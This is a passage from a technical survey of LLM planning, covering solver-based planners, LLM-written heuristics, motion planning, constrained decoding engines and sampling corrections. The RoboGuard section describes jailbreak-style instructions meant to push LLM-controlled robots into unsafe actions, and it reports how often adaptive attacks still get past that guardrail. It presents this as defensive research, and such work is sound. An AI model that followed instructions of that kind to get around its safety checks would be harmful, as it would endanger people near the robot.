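*Planning Anything with Rigor* (2024) extends the approach beyond travel by treating planning tasks in general as optimisation problems. In separate steps, the model defines the problem, formulates it mathematically, writes the solver code, formats the result and reviews its own work.

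An optimiser can also handle preferences. Let $b_i$ be 1 if a plan breaks preference $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that preference. The solver then finds

$$\min \sum_i w_i b_i \quad \text{subject to all hard constraints.}$$

If a rota can give consecutive days off to only one of two people, and their preferences have weights 3 and 1, the solver gives them to the person with the higher weight. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) uses weighted constraints in this way and independently checks that the answer is optimal. The user still has to choose the weights, which people find hard to interpret.

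### Models that write part of the planner

The number of states can grow quickly. With $n$ plates and a one-handed robot, the dishwasher task has

$$2^n(n+2)$$

states, which comes to 12,288 for ten plates and about 34 billion for thirty. Breadth-first search would have to visit a large part of them, although the plan is obvious: open the door, load the plates one by one and close the door.

Planners avoid most of this work with a *heuristic*, which estimates how many actions a given state is from the goal, so the search can try promising states first. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write heuristics in Python. For each domain, they requested 25 versions, tried them on training tasks and kept the best. That heuristic then worked for any new task in the domain without further calls to the model.

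The heuristics DeepSeek R1 wrote solved 373 of 720 test tasks in a simple Python planner. The best traditional heuristic solved 324, even though it ran in Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++. The calls to R1 cost about 77 cents per domain. Many test tasks were far larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks compared with at most 29 in training. The gains varied by domain, and in Floortile R1's heuristic solved 4 tasks while the traditional one solved 14.

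A bad heuristic can slow the search but can't make the planner return an invalid plan, because the planner still applies the preconditions and effects from the domain file. Corrêa and colleagues contrast this with a method by Katz and colleagues, in which a model writes the functions that generate the next states and test for the goal. That method is sound and complete only if both functions are correct, and a person has to help fix them when they aren't.

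Plans that a search finds this way may be longer than necessary. To guarantee the cheapest plan, the standard algorithm A\* needs an *admissible* heuristic, one that never overestimates the remaining cost. Testing can't establish this, because it has to hold for every state of every task. In LeanPlan, the model therefore writes the heuristic together with a proof. The proof covers two conditions on the heuristic $h$:

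$$h(s) = 0 \text{ for every goal state } s, \qquad h(s) \le c(a) + h(s') \text{ whenever action } a \text{ leads from } s \text{ to } s',$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of the action. Applying the second condition along a plan with actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ gives

$$h(s_0) \le c(a_1) + h(s_1) \le \dots \le c(a_1) + \dots + c(a_k) + 0.$$

The estimate at the start is thus no higher than the cost of any plan, including the cheapest.

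For the dishwasher, a heuristic could count the GRAB and PUTIN actions still needed and add one for the final CLOSE until the goal is reached. At the start it gives 3, while the true cost is 4. No action lowers it by more than one, so it is admissible. A better version returns infinity for "hand, closed", so the search skips that dead end.

Pereira and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to write the heuristics and proofs in Lean, a programming language with a small built-in proof checker. The model succeeded in all thirteen domains, taking an average of 70 minutes and $17 per domain. With five minutes of computing time per task, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 tasks from a planning competition, while Scorpion, the leading optimal planner, solved 221. In three new domains that the model can't have seen in public training data, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51.

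Much of LeanPlan's lead came from Spanner, a domain with a trap like the dishwasher's. A worker walks along a one-way path towards some loose nuts, needs one spanner for each, and can't go back if they leave too many spanners behind. The model's heuristic counts the spanners still within reach and abandons a state when there are too few, so LeanPlan solved 72 of these tasks, compared with Scorpion's 30. Without Spanner, LeanPlan led by 209 to 191 on the competition score, and Scorpion did better in four of the ten domains.

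The guarantee has limits:

- It covers only a simple part of PDDL in which every action costs the same.
- Each proof rests on assumptions about the tasks, such as that no two blocks sit directly on the same block. LeanPlan checks them before each search, and it left three test tasks unsolved because they failed the check.
- The proofs certify that a plan is optimal, but they don't certify that a task is impossible.

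The checks also exposed a mistake in the competition's own files, where one training task listed a tile as free while a robot was standing on it.

### Finding a motion

For a robot arm, a list of actions leaves open how the arm should move. Shcherba, Cobo-Briesewitz and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Optimization and Program Search using Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, present MOPS, which divides the problem into three levels:

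1. The language model chooses constraints for the motion, such as positions that the arm has to reach while pushing a block, and guesses their numerical values $\alpha$.
2. An optimiser tries other values of $\alpha$ and keeps those that work best in a physics simulator.
3. For each set of values, a gradient-based solver computes the smoothest path $x(t)$ that meets the constraints:

$$\min_x \int_0^T \lVert \ddot{x}(t) \rVert^2 \, dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x(t), \alpha) \le 0, \;\; h(x(t), \alpha) = 0 \;\text{ for all } t.$$

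Here $\ddot{x}$ is the acceleration, and $g$ and $h$ are the constraints. After each round, the model receives feedback on how good the best motion was and where the objects ended up, and it can change its choice of constraints up to twice.

An earlier system, PRoC3S, also had a model sketch a plan and a simulator check it. MIT CSAIL's *Teaching a robot its limits to complete open-ended tasks safely* reports that it succeeded in eight out of ten attempts at drawing stars and eight out of ten at drawing letters. PRoC3S picks the numbers in its plans at random, which becomes impractical when there are many of them. Shcherba and colleagues compared it with MOPS on six tasks that involved pushing blocks or drawing on a tilted board. MOPS did at least as well on every task, and it was the only method that got all the blocks into a straight line.

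MOPS gives a weaker guarantee than a classical planner. It isn't complete, so a failed search doesn't show that no motion exists. An engineer also has to write a cost function that measures success at each task. The model chooses the constraints, so if it leaves out a safety rule, the solver won't enforce it, and only the cost function could penalise a motion that breaks it.

### What a full description costs

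A verifier can be useful with three rules, like the one about cancelling flights, but a planner needs a complete account of the actions because its search can exploit any gap. Suppose a user asks the robot to clear the table, and the goal in the problem file is `(not (on-table))`. The planner returns the single action GRAB, which is guaranteed to be optimal but leaves the robot holding the plate. A language model would probably have put the plate somewhere sensible, since its training data includes many descriptions of people clearing tables.

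Search time is another drawback and is hard to predict. In tests by Hao and colleagues, Z3 took an average of 38 seconds on the validation requests it solved, but 1.3% of all requests exceeded the 30-minute limit.

*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) lists a steep learning curve and inaccurate extraction of information from ordinary language as weaknesses of solver-based methods. The usual answer to the learning curve is to have a language model write the formal description. This works much better than it did in 2023, and the model can fix many errors with feedback from the planner. But the results vary with the formal language and the examples in the prompt. Huang and colleagues found that models usually did much better with PDDL than with code for Z3, which almost never led to a correct plan on problems with 50 blocks or disguised names. Hao and colleagues got good results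 from Z3 after writing three detailed travel examples by hand, which they describe as time-consuming.

Having a model draft a file is safest when a person can review the file once and reuse it. LLM+P's division of labour therefore still makes sense. An expert approves the domain file, which a model may have drafted, and the model writes only the short problem file for each task.

The strongest language models now solve about as many standard planning tasks as the best classical planners, so finding a plan is no longer the main reason to use a solver. A solver's remaining advantages are that it costs little to run on easy tasks, can produce optimal plans and can prove that a task is impossible.

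### Keeping most of the plan

Sometimes a plan is nearly right, and there are good reasons to keep the rest of it. A traveller whose flight is cancelled has already booked hotels. If $P$ is the existing plan, $F$ is the set of valid plans and $d$ counts the differences between two plans, the ideal repair is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{X \in F} d(P, X).$$

For GRAB, OPEN, PUTIN, CLOSE, the repair swaps the first two actions and leaves the others alone.

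*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to fix an itinerary after a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. In the first, Gemini 3.8 Flash extracts the requirements and Z3 plans the whole trip again. The second, IPyHOPPER, uses no language model. It arranges the plan as a tree of tasks and subtasks, finds the action that fails and replans a task that contains it. If that doesn't work, it moves up the tree and replans a larger part of the trip. In the third, Gemini edits the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items.

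| Approach | One disruption: success | Plan kept | Several disruptions: success | Plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning with Z3 | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| IPyHOPPER | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Editing by the model | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

There were 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with several. "Plan kept" covers only successful repairs. Replanning and IPyHOPPER were equally reliable after one disruption, but replanning changed about a third of the trip, partly because nothing in the Z3 program favored plans close to the old itinerary. Adding $d$ to its objective might narrow the gap but would make the search harder. IPyHOPPER ran out of time on 12 of the 200 cases with several disruptions. After one disruption, editing by the model used about 17 times as many tokens as replanning.

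A failed repair doesn't prove the request is impossible, since a valid plan may exist that looks quite different from the old one. The single-disruption cases included 125 impossible requests, and IPyHOPPER recognised them all. But all 125 were impossible because a required hotel was no longer available, and Yuan and colleagues caution that this isn't a general test of infeasibility.

### Grounding safety rules in the scene

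The repairs above require constraints that someone has already written. For a robot that moves through unfamiliar buildings, a rule such as "do not harm anyone" has to be translated into a statement about particular people and places. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which translates such rules while the robot is working.

RoboGuard uses a second language model, separate from the one that plans. This model receives the safety rules, a list of the robot's commands and a map of the objects and places that the robot has detected. It never sees the user's instructions, so they can't talk it out of a rule. For each rule, it explains step by step what the rule means in the current scene and then writes a temporal formula. With a person and a doorway on the map, two of the formulas could be

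$$\Box \neg \text{goto(person)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box(\text{goto(doorway)} \rightarrow \Diamond \neg \text{goto(doorway)}).$$

The second formula allows the robot to pass through the doorway but not to stop there and block it. RoboGuard joins all the formulas with "and" to form one safety specification.

RoboGuard's next stage draws on *control synthesis*, the computation of behaviour that satisfies a formula. RoboGuard turns the safety specification into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan passes, the robot gets it unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard returns the safety specification in place of the plan, so safety always has priority over the user's request.

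Ravichandran and colleagues describe this as following the user's preferences as far as safety allows, but RoboGuard's published algorithm accepts or rejects the plan as a whole. If one action out of ten is unsafe, it rejects the other nine too, so it preserves much less of a faulty plan than IPyHOPPER does.

In tests with instructions written to provoke dangerous behaviour, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that were carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. The share rose to 5.2% when the instructions were tailored to RoboGuard's internal state. The robot still completed all the harmless tasks in the comparison. Each check took one call to the second model and about 4,000 tokens.

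The automaton enforces whatever formulas it receives, so the remaining failures come mainly from missing or incorrect formulas. Step-by-step reasoning reduced these failures in one set of tests, where 4.3% of attempts to provoke unsafe behaviour succeeded with it and 12.8% without it.

RoboGuard also needs an accurate, up-to-date map. In a trial with a real robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no formula about them and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a formula about people and blocked the next plan, which would have sent the robot towards that person.

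## Restricting output to well-formed text during generation

*Constrained decoding* blocks tokens that would violate a constraint as the model writes, rather than rejecting a plan after it is finished. Users can apply it if they can change the model's logits or if their provider enforces a grammar. The basic version controls only the form of the text and doesn't track the state of the world, such as whether a dishwasher is open.

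### One token at a time

Suppose a plan must consist of action names separated by spaces. This regular expression describes the format:

```
(OPEN|GRAB|PUTIN|CLOSE)( (OPEN|GRAB|PUTIN|CLOSE))*
```

Before the model starts writing, a program called a *grammar engine* compiles the expression into a finite automaton that reads one character at a time. The software then repeats four steps for every token:

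1. The engine looks up the state that the automaton has reached after the text so far.
2. It builds the *mask*, the list of tokens forbidden at this step. A token goes on the list if no well-formed text could begin with the text so far plus that token.
3. The software sets the logits of the forbidden tokens to −∞, which makes their probabilities zero, and divides the other probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again.
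4. It draws a token from what is left, and the automaton moves forward.

Say the model has just written PUT, and the next token is " the" with probability 60%, "IN" with 30%, "I" with 2% and something else with 8%. If only "IN" and "I" can lead to PUTIN, the mask removes the rest, and the probability of "IN" rises to 94% and that of "I" to 6%. The mask also blocks the token that ends the text until an action name is complete.

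Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, state the rule for a vocabulary $V$ and a language $L$, which is the set of all well-formed texts. After the text $x$, the allowed tokens are

$$c(x) = \{v \in V \mid \text{there is some } y \text{ such that } xvy \in L\}.$$

If the engine computes this set exactly, every text the model finishes is well-formed. But $y$ can have any length, so the rule doesn't make the model finish. The model could repeat OPEN CLOSE forever without breaking the rule, and a token limit may cut the text off in the middle of a name.

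Masking prevents the schema errors that remain after training. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time on OpenAI's own benchmark, and 100% of the time with masking added.

### Tokens that cross boundaries

A grammar describes text in units such as names, commas and brackets, and a model's tokens often straddle them. Moskal, Nori and colleagues, in *LLGuidance*, show how the Llama tokenizer splits this line:

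```
{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}
```

The text becomes twelve tokens. One of them, `":"`, closes the field name, adds the colon and opens the text value, so an engine that required one grammar symbol per token would reject it. The single word ULTIMATE takes three tokens. Grammar engines therefore check the characters or bytes inside each token.

Engines usually avoid testing every token by arranging the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. Moskal and colleagues illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of twelve tokens and a format that allows only digits. Five of the tokens start with "a". The engine tests "a", rejects it and skips the other four. It accepts 1, 10, 103 and 108, then rejects "1e" and skips the two longer tokens that begin with it. The engine runs six tests instead of twelve, and the reduction is much larger with 128,000 tokens.

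Masking can also make the model split a word into tokens in an unusual way. PUTIN could be PUT + IN or P + UT + IN, and a character-level grammar accepts both. Training text almost always contains one standard split, so the model has had little training on what follows the other.

### Why nested formats need a stack

A flat list of actions needs only a finite automaton. A plan with branches inside branches needs more, because the closing brackets have to match the opening ones. Take a format in which a plan is a bracketed list and each item is either an action or another plan:

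```
plan: "[" item ("," item)* "]"
item: "OPEN" | "GRAB" | "PUTIN" | "CLOSE" | plan
```

After `[OPEN,[GRAB`, two lists are open, so the tokens `]` and `]]` are allowed but `]]]` isn't. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can count open brackets only up to some fixed depth. The rules for nesting lists form a *context-free grammar*, in which a rule can refer to itself. The corresponding machine is a *pushdown automaton*, which adds an entry to a stack when a list opens and removes one when a list closes.

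Stacks make masks harder to prepare in advance. With a finite automaton, an engine can compute one mask per state and look it up later. Outlines, an early open-source library, works this way, and according to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), its average computation per token is constant regardless of the text's length. A stack can grow without limit, so it has infinitely many possible states, and there is no obvious way to cover them all with a finite table of masks.

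### How engines keep the delay small

The simplest engine runs the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. In *XGrammar*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) measured 65.8 milliseconds per token for a version close to this. That is about ten times as long as the 8-billion-parameter model they used takes to produce a token, which is about 6 milliseconds.

XGrammar cuts this down by sorting tokens beforehand. For most tokens, the top of the stack determines whether they are allowed, so the engine stores the answer. Only tokens like `]]]`, which close the current rule and continue into whatever surrounds it, require checking the whole stack. With the JSON grammar and Llama 3.1, that left 1,134 of 128,000 tokens, and a further check of what can follow each rule reduced them to 120. The average time fell to 0.018 milliseconds. The processor also computes the mask while the graphics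 card runs the model, so the time per output token rose only from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

LLGuidance, from Microsoft Research, groups characters into words with a fast automaton and calls the slower parser for only 0.1% to 1% of token checks. Moskal and colleagues report that it takes about 50 microseconds per mask and 2 milliseconds to start up. OpenAI had switched to LLGuidance by May 2025.

By building a third engine, PSC, Li and colleagues showed that a finite table is possible after all. For each token, the set of stacks that accept it is a regular language, so a finite automaton can read the stack once and return the complete mask. Their comparison figures differ greatly from those XGrammar's developers published.

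| Engine | Its developers' figure for JSON | Average in the PSC comparison (JSON schemas, Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | under 40 µs | 26,258 µs |
| LLGuidance | about 50 µs | 73 µs |
| PSC | 2.3 µs | 2.3 µs |

Both XGrammar figures may be correct, because the test sets differ and a few very difficult schemas can dominate an average. Timing an engine on one's own schema is safer. At the slowest figure in the table, an engine adds about a second to a 43-token plan, and at the others it adds at most a few milliseconds.

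PSC's speed depends on preparation, which took 28 seconds for an average JSON schema and 1.3 hours and 255 gigabytes of memory for the database language SQL. That is practical for a planner that uses one format all day, but not for an agent whose list of tools changes with every request or a program that sends a new list of allowed actions after every step. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine designed for such cases. It reuses the parts that two grammars share and postpones the rest of the work until generation reaches it. Compiling a set of tools took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the first XGrammar, and generation was at most 6% slower than without any constraint.

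Large grammars still slow generation. In *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) found that XGrammar-2 made generation two to nine times slower for grammars such as that of C++. Their method, CFGzip, groups tokens that the grammar treats alike, such as most variable names, so the engine can check one token for the whole group. Under the C++ grammar, Llama's 128,256 tokens fall into 3,095 groups, which take little more than a second to find. Grouping does not change the output. A grammar for plans is usually much smaller than that of C++, so CFGzip will matter mainly to users whose plans are programs.

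### Models that don't write from left to right

The methods described so far rely on the text growing from left to right. *Diffusion language models* start with a row of blanks and fill them in any order, several at a time. A parser can't process text with blanks in it, and any check must consider whether valid text fits in the number of blanks available. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `for` loop in C with one blank between its brackets. The loop needs two semicolons there, which normally take two tokens, so placing the closing bracket after a single blank can make the program invalid.

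LAVE fills the blanks before a new token with the model's own guesses and accepts the token only if the parser can continue from at least one of the results. With ten guesses, it found a valid filling in 97% to 98% of the cases where one existed. LAVE therefore occasionally rejects a good token, but syntactic correctness was close to 100% in nearly all of the tests.

*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher et al., 2025) adjusts the probabilities for the whole text after each round until the most likely text satisfies the constraint. The method produced no violations in tests on toxic language, molecules and instructions. Its convergence guarantee covers only convex sets of allowed outputs, so the absence of violations is an experimental result, not a proof.

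### How masking distorts the model's choices

Dong and colleagues point out that masking preserves the relative probabilities of the valid tokens. This is true at each step, but masking can badly distort the relative probabilities of whole texts.

Suppose a text can begin with token A, which has probability 0.9, or token B, which has probability 0.1. If the model then generates without restrictions, the text is well-formed 1% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. Both tokens have some well-formed continuation, so the mask allows both, and the model picks A 90% of the time.

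Now compare this with what the model would write if it simply happened to produce a well-formed text:

$$P(A \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.009}{0.059} \approx 15\%.$$

Masking starts with A six times as often as it should, and then forces the model into a continuation that it considered very unlikely.

In general, let $g(x)$ be the probability that free writing from $x$ ends in a well-formed text. The correct probability of the next token $v$ is

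$$p(v \mid x)\,\frac{g(xv)}{g(x)}.$$

Masking checks only whether $g(xv)$ is above zero and treats 1% and 50% alike.

*Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* gives an example of how a valid but wrong answer results. A model must name the museum where the Mona Lisa hangs, choosing from a catalogue that contains "Louvre Museum" and "Musée d'Orsay". It starts with "Musée" and would have continued with "du Louvre", but the mask blocks that, and the output becomes "Musée d'Orsay". Similarly, if a robot's map lists "sink" and "kitchen table" and the model starts to write "kitchen sink", the mask could send the robot to the table.

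The distortion nearly disappears when the model would follow the format anyway. If A and B led to well-formed text 99% and 95% of the time, the correct share of A would be 90.4%, and masking would give 90%. So it helps to describe the format in the prompt, list the exact names and show an example, even when an engine enforces the format and names.

### Correcting the distortion

The oldest correction is *rejection sampling*, which is the checking loop with plain resampling and a parser as the verifier. The model writes without a mask, and the accepted texts have exactly the right proportions. In the example, only 5.9% of attempts succeed, so each accepted text costs about 17 attempts. (Some engines reject single tokens instead, drawing again until one fits. That gives the same proportions as masking, distortion included.)

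At a 93% success rate, rejecting failed answers and retrying takes fewer than 1.1 attempts on average. With a capable model, a user can therefore start without a grammar and turn it on only if the answers keep failing.

Other methods keep the mask and estimate $g$. To illustrate them with the example, assume that a violation can happen only at the token right after A or B.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described the distortion and proposed an algorithm that learns from its own samples. It starts with $g$ set to 1 for every allowed token, which is ordinary masking. When a sample passes through A, the algorithm finds that 99% of the probability after A belongs to forbidden tokens and lowers its estimate for A to 0.01. The weights become 0.009 for A and 0.1 for B, so A's share drops from 90% to 8%. Once a sample passes through B, the estimate for B falls to 0.5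 and A's share settles at 15%. Real texts have far more branches, and the proportions become correct only after many samples for the same prompt, so the method has almost no benefit for someone who needs a single plan.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) combines this memory with rejection. The method records every invalid beginning it finds and subtracts its probability from later attempts, so no later attempt repeats one. If one forbidden token accounts for all of the 99% after A, a single failure there raises the next attempt's chance of success from 6% to 54%. The accepted texts still have exactly the right proportions.

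*Sequential Monte Carlo* writes several texts side by side. Each text carries a weight, and at every step the software multiplies that weight by the share of probability that the mask left over. From time to time it drops texts with low weights and copies those with high ones. With ten texts, nine would typically start with A and one with B. After the next token, each A text weighs 0.01 and the B text weighs 0.5, so the A texts hold

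$$\frac{9 \times 0.01}{9 \times 0.01 + 0.5} \approx 15\%$$

of the total weight, which is the correct share. The match is exact only for this typical draw. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten texts starts with B, and then no weighting can help. The approximation improves as the number of texts grows, and so does the computation.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, on tasks that included writing planning goals in PDDL. Small open models outperformed models more than eight times their size. The tests also used checks on meaning, such as running partial programs, so the grammar and the weights explain only part of the gain. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation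 each step needs. Their method checks only the tokens it draws, and uses the failed draws to estimate how much probability a full mask would have removed.

*Markov-chain sampling* starts from one valid text and revises it. In the version that Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, the software cuts the text at some point and has the model rewrite the rest under the mask. It then accepts or refuses the new text $y'$ in place of the old text $y$ with probability

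$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y')\,q(y \mid y')}{p(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}\right),$$

where $p$ is the model's own probability for a text and $q$ is the probability of proposing it. If every rewrite in the example starts from the beginning, a change from A to B always goes through, and a change from B to A does so 2% of the time. A's share falls from 90% to 37% after ten rewrites and 21% after twenty, and approaches 15%. Every text along the way is well-formed, so the user can stop at any time.

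| Method | Access needed | Proportions among valid texts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | provider-side grammar or full logits | can be badly wrong | one text |
| Rejection of whole texts | text only | exact | 1 ÷ (share of valid texts) attempts |
| Grammar-aligned decoding | full logits | correct after many samples | many samples for the same prompt |
| Adaptive rejection | full logits | exact | fewer attempts than plain rejection |
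| Sequential Monte Carlo | full logits | correct as the number of texts grows | several texts at once |
| Markov-chain sampling | full logits | correct after many rewrites | one partial rewrite per step |

*Beam search* is a partial remedy that takes less computation. It keeps the few most probable beginnings at each step, so "Louvre Museum" can remain an option until "Musée" turns out to be a poor start. In the sketch-guided paper's test of extracting facts from text, keeping two beginnings instead of one raised the accuracy of a masked 7-billion-parameter model from 25.8 to 32.8 on a scale of 100. Keeping eight added less than a point. Beam search does not guarantee the proportions in which different outputs appear.

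Most of these corrections require probabilities that a user of a closed model can't see when the provider enforces the grammar, so the user can't apply them. Even a perfect correction only reproduces the model's own distribution over well-formed texts. If the model's plans usually start with grabbing the plate, the corrected sampler's plans will too.

### Do format rules harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started a dispute by reporting that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats like JSON than when they answered in free text. The reasoning tasks included school mathematics and joining the last letters of several words. Stricter formats tended to cause larger losses, but a strict format often helped on classification tasks, where the answer is one label from a list.

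One of their examples suggests a cause. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field. Since a model generates text from left to right, it produced the answer before any reasoning.

Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) for .txt, which develops Outlines and so has an interest in the outcome. Kurt objected that the constrained and unconstrained conditions used different prompts, and argued that the constrained one should get an equally good prompt and room to reason. With matched prompts, Llama 3 8B scored one to four points higher on each of the three reasoning tasks when its output was constrained.

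The two results are compatible because Tam and colleagues tested formats that leave too little room for reasoning or change its order, while Kurt tested formats that do neither. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading by arguing on theoretical grounds that a model restricted to short final answers can solve only a narrower class of problems, because it has nowhere to write intermediate steps. In its experiments, switching between free reasoning and constrained answers improved accuracy on mathematics and logic problems by up to ten points over fully constrained and unconstrained baselines.

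Tests of tool calls look more favourable to constraints, but they partly measure whether the calls are readable. In XGrammar-2's tests on a function-calling benchmark, constraints raised the share of correct calls by Llama 3.1 70B from 45.6% to 86.4%. Most of the gain came from calls that had been unreadable. Without constraints, 51.9% of calls fitted the schema, and 88% of those were correct, about the same as with constraints. For the 8-billion-parameter version, 89% of the calls that fitted the schema were correct without constraints, and 81% with them. The test can't show whether constraints made the smaller model less accurate or whether the calls it formatted correctly without them were just easier.

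The practical remedy is to leave the reasoning free and constrain only the plan. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes how to do this with an open-weight model. The user defines two regions. The first, between markers that open and close the reasoning, allows any text, and the second must match the schema. A limit on the first region, such as 256 tokens, keeps the model from reasoning forever. LLGuidance supports similar grammars.

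If the schema covers the entire answer, it can place a text field for the reasoning before the plan. The order matters, and XGrammar enforces the declared order by default. Its `any_order` option turns this off and also stops XGrammar from checking that every required field is present. If the schema requires a reasoning field and a plan field, an answer with two reasoning fields and no plan would then pass.

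Most of these experiments used small or older models that reasoned in the answer itself. Many current models reason in a separate block first, so a schema that applies only to the final answer should do less harm. It is still worth comparing results with and without the schema on one's own tasks, since this takes only two runs of the same test set.

### Letting a small model do the formatting

Another way to separate thinking from formatting is to give them to different models. Geng, Döner and colleagues proposed this in 2024 for closed models that offered neither grammars nor full logits. In *sketch-guided constrained decoding*, the closed model answers freely, and its answer $y^*$ serves as a sketch. A small open model on the user's own computer then rewrites the sketch under a mask:

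$$z^* \approx \arg\max_{z \in C} P_{\text{small}}(z \mid x, y^*),$$

where $x$ is the original request and $C$ is the set of texts that the grammar allows. The closed model might write "open the dishwasher, pick up the plate, load it and shut the door", and the small one would turn this into OPEN GRAB PUTIN CLOSE.

The main test was to extract facts from sentences using only names from a catalogue of 1.5 million entities and 857 relations in Wikidata, a public database. On one dataset, 45% of the facts GPT-4 wrote contained a name outside the catalogue, and none did after LLaMA-2-7B rewrote them. The overall score, which combines the share of extracted facts that are right with the share of right facts that are extracted, rose only from 43.6 to 46.1, which is within the margin of error. The rewritten output contained more of the right facts (57% instead of 45%) but also more wrong ones. On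 a second dataset, the score rose from 45.2 to 52.4.

The guarantee covers only the grammar. In a second test, on marking the syntactic structure of sentences, the grammar made every label valid but didn't require the output to include every word of the sentence. The share of outputs with missing words grew from 2.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4 and from 2.3% to 16.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A planner could lose an action in the same way. If CLOSE disappears, OPEN GRAB PUTIN is still well-formed, but the door stays open. The verifier therefore has to check the rewritten plan, not the sketch.

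When logits are available, masking the strong model directly works better than having the small model rewrite its sketch. On the first dataset, LLaMA-2-70B scored 25.7 alone, 32.5 with the rewrite, and 42.3 with direct masking.

Provider-side grammars have made the method mostly unnecessary, because the strong model can now write in the required format itself. A user who wants to separate reasoning from formatting can also send the model's unconstrained answer back to it with a schema. The small model remains useful for services without grammar support and for formats that exceed the provider's limits, such as a catalogue of 1.5 million names.

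## Restricting output to plans that reach the goal during generation

A mask can track the state of the plate and the door as well as check the spelling of the actions. The simplest such mask blocks every action whose preconditions don't hold. At the start of the dishwasher task, it blocks PUTIN and CLOSE but allows GRAB, so the robot can still grab the plate and get stuck holding it, which happens about three times out of four.

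A *reachability mask* avoids this trap. Before the model starts writing, a program works backwards through the state table:

1. It puts the goal state, "inside, closed", into a set.
2. It adds every state from which a single action leads into the set.
3. It repeats the second step until the set stops growing.

The program adds "inside, open", then "hand, open", "table, open" and "table, closed". It never adds "hand, closed", because no action leads out of that state. During generation, the mask allows an action only if it leads to a state in the set. It therefore forbids GRAB at the start, which raises the probability of OPEN from 27% to 100%. The mask also blocks the token that ends the text until the plan has reached the goal. To keep the model from opening and closing the door forever, the program can limit the plan's length and forbid any action that would leave the goal too far away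 to reach within that limit.

In a task this small, one regular expression covers every valid plan:

```
(OPEN CLOSE)* OPEN GRAB PUTIN CLOSE (OPEN CLOSE)*
```

The star stands for any number of repetitions, including none. While the plate is on the table and the door is closed, only OPEN keeps the goal reachable. With the door open, the robot can close it again or grab the plate, and after GRAB the next two actions must be PUTIN and CLOSE. The plan can stop there or open and close the door a few more times. Like the earlier version with at most three repetitions, the expression could serve as a provider-side grammar, which would enforce the goal without revealing any of the model's probabilities. This example is constructed, and it works because the task has only six states.

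### How the number of states grows

An automaton for *n* different plates needs all 2ⁿ(*n* + 2) states of the task. When the hand is empty, each plate is either on the table or inside, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements. When the hand holds a plate, there are *n* · 2ⁿ⁻¹ more, and the door doubles the total. Twenty plates require about 23 million states. Providers' limits on schema or grammar size would rule out such an automaton with far fewer plates.

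A coarser description can make the automaton much smaller. If the plates are identical and the actions don't name them, the automaton only has to count the plates inside, which takes 4*n* + 2 states, or 82 for twenty plates. But if one plate has to go in the top rack, the automaton must track that plate separately.

### Weighing each token by what can follow

A reachability mask checks only whether the goal can still be reached after each possible action. Suppose the robot has opened the door and may take at most six actions, including that one. The mask allows both GRAB and CLOSE. If the model gives CLOSE 60% and GRAB 40%, software that always picks the more probable action closes the door again. The mask then forces OPEN, GRAB, PUTIN, CLOSE. The full plan is valid, but opening and closing the door at the start achieves nothing.

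Ctrl-G, a method by Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, replaces the yes or no with a probability. Let α be the constraint and $x_t$ the next token. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \alpha) = \frac{p(x_t, \alpha \mid x_{<t})}{p(\alpha \mid x_{<t})} = p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\frac{p(\alpha \mid x_{\le t})}{p(\alpha \mid x_{<t})}.$$

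The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rule is therefore to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the finished text will satisfy α if the model continues from that token. The same factor corrects the distortion that masking causes in well-formed text, and here α can include the goal.

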